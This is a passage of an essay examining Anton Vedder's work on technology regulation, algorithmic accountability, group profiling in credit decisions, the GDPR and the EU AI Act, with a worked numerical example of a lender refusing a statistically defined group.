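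This seems too optimistic, because noticing a problem does not make it easier to solve. A government could monitor its online tax system carefully while closing its tax offices, and learn how many people needed them only after the last one had closed. Someone also has to keep change possible. Leenes and colleagues recommend periodic evaluations and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the legislature renews it. These make rules easier to change, but do less about the technology itself. Offline alternatives may be more useful here, because they preserve another way of doing the job. Vedder and Custers propose them for people who are excluded, but they may also be the chapter's best answer to Collingridge's dilemma. However, someone has to pay for them every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

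Continuous appraisal also favours organisations that can afford to take part. A large company can send someone to every consultation, while a group representing older people may not have the staff. Leenes and colleagues warn that regulation involving many stakeholders may end up serving private interests, and that frequent revision makes the law less certain. Vedder and Custers give powerful parties more responsibility, but do not consider that these parties may also dominate the discussion about what counts as a harm.

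### Four dilemmas about robots

Leenes and colleagues describe four dilemmas that regulators face besides when to act. They connect these dilemmas with four ways of influencing behaviour: law, the market, social norms and technology itself.

- Law: a rule about a particular technology soon becomes outdated, but a general rule may leave people unsure what it requires. A right to secrecy of "communication" also covers email, while a right to secrecy of the "post" may not.
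- The market: strict liability protects victims, but may discourage companies from developing driverless cars or robotic limbs. Leenes and colleagues suggest that insurance might solve the problem for cars. For robotic limbs, they suggest exempting producers from liability and compensating victims in another way.
- Social norms: a government may want robots for reasons of safety or efficiency when much of the public opposes them. It then has to decide whether to follow public opinion or try to change it.
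- Technology: a machine can make it impossible to break a rule, which is very effective. But its designers may not have consulted the people who have to live with the rule, and those people may eventually forget that it is a rule at all.

Vedder and Custers mainly help a regulator decide who should be involved, and leave these trade-offs open. Even if the manufacturer, the insurer and the ministry all share responsibility for a driverless car, the ministry still has to decide how strict the manufacturer's liability should be. Leenes and colleagues want regulators to settle such questions using the fundamental rights and values of the European legal order. They admit that this framework needs constant attention too, and that considerations such as security tend to override other values in practice.

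The dilemma about technology also suggests an objection to value-sensitive design that Vedder and Custers do not make. Even designers who foresee every effect may take a decision away from the user by building a value into the machine. Leenes and colleagues describe a smart home for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps turned off automatically if left on for some time, but he could override the system. Its developers struck this balance by consulting people and adapting the system to him. The mother in Vedder's essay, who left the gas on and valued her independence, might have accepted a system like this.

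### Tools that arrived before the appraisal

During the COVID-19 pandemic, employers and schools had to introduce digital tools before anyone could appraise them properly. In *Digital Tools and COVID-19*, Vedder, Siapka and colleagues (2021) evaluate the large-scale introduction of such tools in the workplace and in education, and offer starting points for discussing how the tools affect the boundary between the public and private spheres. They think what people consider private depends partly on context, including conventions and social, political, economic and technological developments.

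If they are right, judging a technology after it has been introduced is harder than it seems, because the technology can change the standard by which people judge it. Suppose a school requires pupils to keep their cameras on during lessons at home. At first, many families may feel that the school is looking into their bedrooms. A review two years later might find that hardly anyone minds, which could mean that the worry was unfounded or that pupils now expect less privacy. The reviewers could not tell which without a record of what families thought at the beginning, and a school in an emergency is unlikely to make one.

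Vedder and colleagues discuss the immediate legal and ethical challenges first, then the possible longer-term effects on the boundary. The distinction affects who should act. A school can fix an immediate problem, such as recordings that too many people can open, by changing a setting, but it may not notice a general change in what people regard as private and could not reverse it. A sunset clause would make sense for tools introduced in an emergency. Permission to use the cameras would end on a fixed date, and the school would have to justify any extension to the families.

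## How Vedder judges European regulation of data and AI

Vedder thinks organisations that use algorithms should have to account for what they do. In *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment*, Vedder and Naudts (2017) define accountability as the ability to give some forum of people or organisations good reasons that explain and justify a decision. The forum may be hypothetical, so a bank should have its reasons ready before anyone asks. An explanation alone is not enough, because a bank can explain that its software gave an applicant a low score without showing that the score was a good reason to refuse the loan.

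Vedder and Naudts wrote after the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 but before it began to apply in 2018. They conclude that its accountability rules can only partly deal with algorithms that search very large data sets for patterns. They accept the GDPR's general approach, which is to permit useful processing and hold those responsible to account instead of ruling out uses from the outset. This fits Vedder's dislike of the negative view of technology in Europe. But they object that the GDPR misses many of the ways in which algorithms affect people.

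### Why algorithms are hard to account for

Some of the difficulty is technical. Most people cannot read program code, and even experts who can may fail to predict what it will do with a large data set. Some algorithms rely on random choices, and credit scorers often combine several algorithms. Before an algorithm can run, someone has to collect the data, put them in a usable form and sometimes remove part of them. One algorithm may also use the output of another. For example, a landlord who screens tenants with software that uses credit scores may know how the software weighs a score, but not how the credit agency calculated it.

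The rest of the difficulty comes from the context. An algorithm always serves a purpose that somebody chose, so Vedder and Naudts reject the common view that the "computer knows best". An algorithm's effects also depend on the data, the people and the other technologies around it. It may lead an organisation to treat people according to what past patterns suggest they will do, regardless of what they actually do. Trade secrets make this harder to examine, but Vedder and Naudts treat them as a separate problem because a legislature could overrule a company's choice to keep an algorithm secret, whereas it could not make a complicated algorithm simple.

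### A group in which most people repay

Vedder has written since the 1990s about one contextual problem, the non-distributive group profile, a statement that is true of a group on average but may be false of any given member. In *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, Vedder (2018) imagines that an algorithm finds a raised risk of a fatal disease among people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Mary owns both, so as a member of the group she counts as high-risk, though she may be the healthiest person in the world. If she sold the car, she might no longer count as high-risk, although her body would not have changed.

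Credit shows what such a profile can do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a lender finds that 1,000 applicants share an odd combination of traits: they apply after midnight, on an old phone, from a rented flat. Of these, 80 will default, a rate of 8%, and 920 will repay. Each loan is for €1,000. The lender earns €60 if the borrower repays and loses the full €1,000 if not. Its average result per loan is:

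0.92 × €60 − 0.08 × €1,000 = −€24.80

The lender would break even at a default rate of about 5.7%, so it refuses all 1,000 people. Its statistics are accurate and its decision makes commercial sense, but 920 people are denied loans they would have repaid.

Data protection rights do little for one of the 920. She can ask to see her data, but they are correct, so she has nothing to rectify. If she has them erased, the lender still has the profile, which it derived from other people's records, and will need the same facts about her when she applies again. If she asks for an explanation, she learns that she belongs to a group with an 8% default rate, which is true. She may be able to have a person review the decision, but the reviewer will see the same 8% rate. Vedder and Naudts warn that people can be reluctant to decide against an algorithm because its basis seems rational.

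A good reviewer might ask for more evidence. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 have already repaid an earlier loan, and only 18 of them (3%) will default. The lender can expect to make €28.20 on each of these loans, so it accepts them. But the other 400 include 62 who will default (15.5%), so the lender refuses the whole group with more confidence than before, although 338 would have repaid. Better information has helped most of the original 1,000 but has not removed the problem. Vedder and Naudts similarly say that more classification can increase both fair and unfair differentiation.

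A lender could object that all credit decisions rely on generalisations, since even a repayment record supports only a generalisation about people who have repaid before. Vedder thinks it may be unfair to judge people adversely on a group characteristic that they do not know about, or that depends on their seemingly random circumstances rather than on themselves. He sees this as a threat to individuality, which he considers a fundamental value in its own right. His distinction is sound but seems to be one of degree. A borrower's repayment record reflects something she did, and she can understand and dispute it, which is much less true of her owning an old phone. Vedder does not say how far a trait must be from a person's own conduct before its use becomes unfair, which a regulator would need to know.

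Equality law does not solve the problem either, because it mostly lists protected grounds, such as gender, race and religion, and contexts, such as employment and education. People with old phones who apply after midnight are not on any such list, and they probably do not know that they are a group. Vedder and Naudts therefore want a broad notion of unfair differentiation that includes unequal treatment the law does not yet cover.

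Data analysis can affect people even when no one makes a decision based on it. In the 2018 essay, Mary, who is interested in epidemiology, reads about the finding in a journal. She looks at the dog and the car outside, and trembles. Patient law in many countries gives people a right not to know about unintended results of medical tests. Vedder asks whether people need similar protection against bad news from data analysis, but leaves the question open.

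### Where the GDPR falls short

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller must be able to show that it complies, keep records, build data protection into its systems, and assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins. Individuals have a right to certain information and a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them.

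Vedder and Naudts first object that these rules apply only to personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person. A supermarket chain could use anonymised data to conclude that a district is unprofitable, and close its shop there without processing any resident's personal data. Vedder adds that even data that isn't about people can affect them. An analysis of seeds or the weather could change how people farm and what they eat.

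He also concedes that data protection law covers a non-distributive profile once someone applies it to an identifiable person, and that the law may then provide a solution. In the credit example, the refused borrower therefore has rights under the GDPR, though they may not get her the loan. The law is weakest where a profile affects people's surroundings but no one applies it to an identifiable person, as with the supermarket or the article that Mary reads.

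The right concerning automated decisions also has gaps. It may not apply once a human takes part in the decision, and it has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but they need to understand the algorithm to do this well. Vedder and Naudts doubt that even the controller or the designer will always understand it. They also think the right places a heavy burden on individuals, who would have to examine decisions about themselves repeatedly.

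The GDPR also requires controllers to give meaningful information about the "logic involved" in an automated decision. Vedder and Naudts ask whether this means the mathematics or the substantive argument behind the decision. A controller could disclose its purposes and the categories of data it uses without telling people which factor counted most.

The EU's Court of Justice has since partly addressed these two complaints. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. So the GDPR has turned out somewhat stronger than it looked in 2017. Neither judgment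 helps people who are affected by a profile even though none of their own data was processed.

Another weakness of an impact assessment is that it takes place before processing starts. Algorithms can produce results that nobody predicted, and companies value large data sets partly because algorithms can find new purposes for them. Vedder and Naudts therefore consider it important to hold controllers to account afterwards as well. Vedder and Custers similarly think that appraisal should continue throughout a technology's life.

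Finally, it is unclear who should receive the account. The GDPR focuses mainly on the individual whose data a controller processes and on data protection authorities. But a credit score may later affect someone's chance of renting a flat or getting a job, and an authority that specialises in data protection might overlook this.

### What Vedder would add

Vedder and Naudts say they can offer only a rough outline of an answer. They want controllers to begin by using impact assessments to judge whether an algorithmic decision is desirable in its wider context. If risks appear, designers could make the decision process more transparent. Engineers, ethicists, companies and NGOs should exchange knowledge, and oversight bodies should monitor industries that use algorithms heavily. Once risks in a sector become clear, legislators could set up an authority for it. Codes of conduct could help too,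 although Vedder and Naudts regret that the GDPR mentions stakeholder involvement in such codes only in its preamble.

A year later, Vedder proposed a regime that would cover data processing that involves no personal data. It would make whoever controls the processing accountable, and could require records, impact assessments, transparency and reports to data authorities whose remit extends beyond personal data. These authorities would include representatives of companies and NGOs, and ethicists and lawyers who could help articulate moral and legal problems. He regards transparency as only a first step, because people who can see how an algorithm works may still disagree about whether its use is fair.

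This is a sensible response to the problem of unknown groups. The 920 borrowers cannot complain as a group because they do not know they are one, but an authority with access to the lender's records could find them. It would then have to decide whether the lender had done anything wrong, but Vedder gives it a procedure for deliberating and no standard for reaching a conclusion. He also does not say what powers the authority would have, or how it would choose between a company's interests and an NGO's objections.

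Naudts and Vedder come closer to a standard in their chapter on fairness for *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (ed. Smuha, 2025). They start from the idea that a fair procedure is not arbitrary, and consider three meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, unconstrained by rules set in advance, and irrational. The lender in the example could pass all three tests by publishing its rule, applying it to everyone and pointing to a real difference in default rates. Naudts and Vedder conclude that such tests are too easy for AI to satisfy, because data analysis can make almost any difference between people seem relevant.

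Naudts and Vedder think we also need a view about what a decision should achieve. A distributive view concerns who receives goods such as jobs and credit. A relational view concerns how people and institutions treat each other, including whether an organisation reduces someone to a stereotype or denies them a say in decisions that affect their lives. They mention Dutch risk-scoring algorithms for childcare benefits, which treated ethnic minorities and people living in poverty as more likely to commit fraud. On a relational view, this would wrong people even if they kept their benefits.

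They also imagine a lender that judges applicants' trustworthiness by their keystrokes as they fill in a form. They suggest that if the aim is equal opportunity or equal social standing, we should scrutinise any interference with it, even when the people affected do not belong to a recognised social group. This gives the authority better questions to ask about the midnight applicants, but not a way to answer them. Naudts and Vedder say they do not intend to promote one decisive view of fairness.

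### The guidelines and the AI Act

Since 2017 the EU has produced two instruments that deal with AI directly. On 8 April 2019 an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published its guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Their seven requirements, listed in CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, are that an AI system should leave people in control, work reliably and safely, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open to scrutiny, treat different groups fairly, benefit society and the environment, and have someone accountable for it. An assessment list is meant to help organisations check whether they meet these requirements. The guidelines are voluntary, so they face the usual objection that nobody can enforce soft law. In *Laying down the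 law on AI*, the digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a staff member in the group, supported their aims but called the guidelines only a first step.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding. It bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need safety checks, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, deciding access to public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to meet transparency rules, and separate duties apply to general-purpose models.

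No direct assessment of the guidelines by Vedder seems to be available in Dutch or English, and he does not appear to have published an overall assessment of the AI Act. His publications listed on researchportal.be run to 2023. The most recent include a Dutch article with Naudts on AI and the principle of equality (2020), but no title about the guidelines or the AI Act.

Naudts and Vedder make one criticism of the Act in the fairness chapter. They say that it gives considerable power to the providers of high-risk systems and to opaque standardisation bodies, and that industry will largely decide what counts as fair unless the public, civil society and academics can contest the choices these bodies make. The criticism is serious because a provider that follows the official European technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements. A technical committee may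 therefore settle a question about fairness that most people would expect a parliament to answer.

### The 2017 criticisms and the AI Act

Vedder and Naudts do not appear to have tested their 2017 criticisms against the Act, so this comparison is not theirs. The Act's scope is a clear improvement, because it classifies many systems by their use, whether or not the data are personal. This is also closer to Vedder's advice to look at practices instead of devices. The lender's scoring system would count as high-risk even if the lender had built it entirely from anonymised records. But the list of uses is limited. For example, it covers targeted job advertisements but not ordinary local advertising, which Vedder and Naudts mention as one way profiles affect people whose data nobody has collected.

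The Act also deals with much of their complaint about timing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, collect data on its performance after sale, and report serious incidents. However, they only have to manage known or reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. When they examine their data for bias, the only discrimination they must look for is the kind EU law prohibits. A provider could therefore do all this conscientiously without noticing the midnight applicants.

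Impact assessment has become broader, though unevenly. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, a partial recognition that algorithms affect groups as well as individuals. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to select staff does not have to do this assessment.

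When a listed high-risk system plays a role in a decision that has significant adverse effects on someone, the Act gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision, so it avoids the gap that Vedder and Naudts found in the GDPR. The Act also requires human overseers to be able to recognise their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the borrower would still get the true explanation that her group has an 8% default rate, and the Act does not entitle her to a decision based on her own record.

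The Act also does not create the authority that Vedder wanted in 2018. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. An EU-level advisory forum includes industry, civil society and academics, similar to the broad membership he wanted for the authority, but it can only give advice.

Much of this is not yet in force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, a borrower refused a loan because of a group profile has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.
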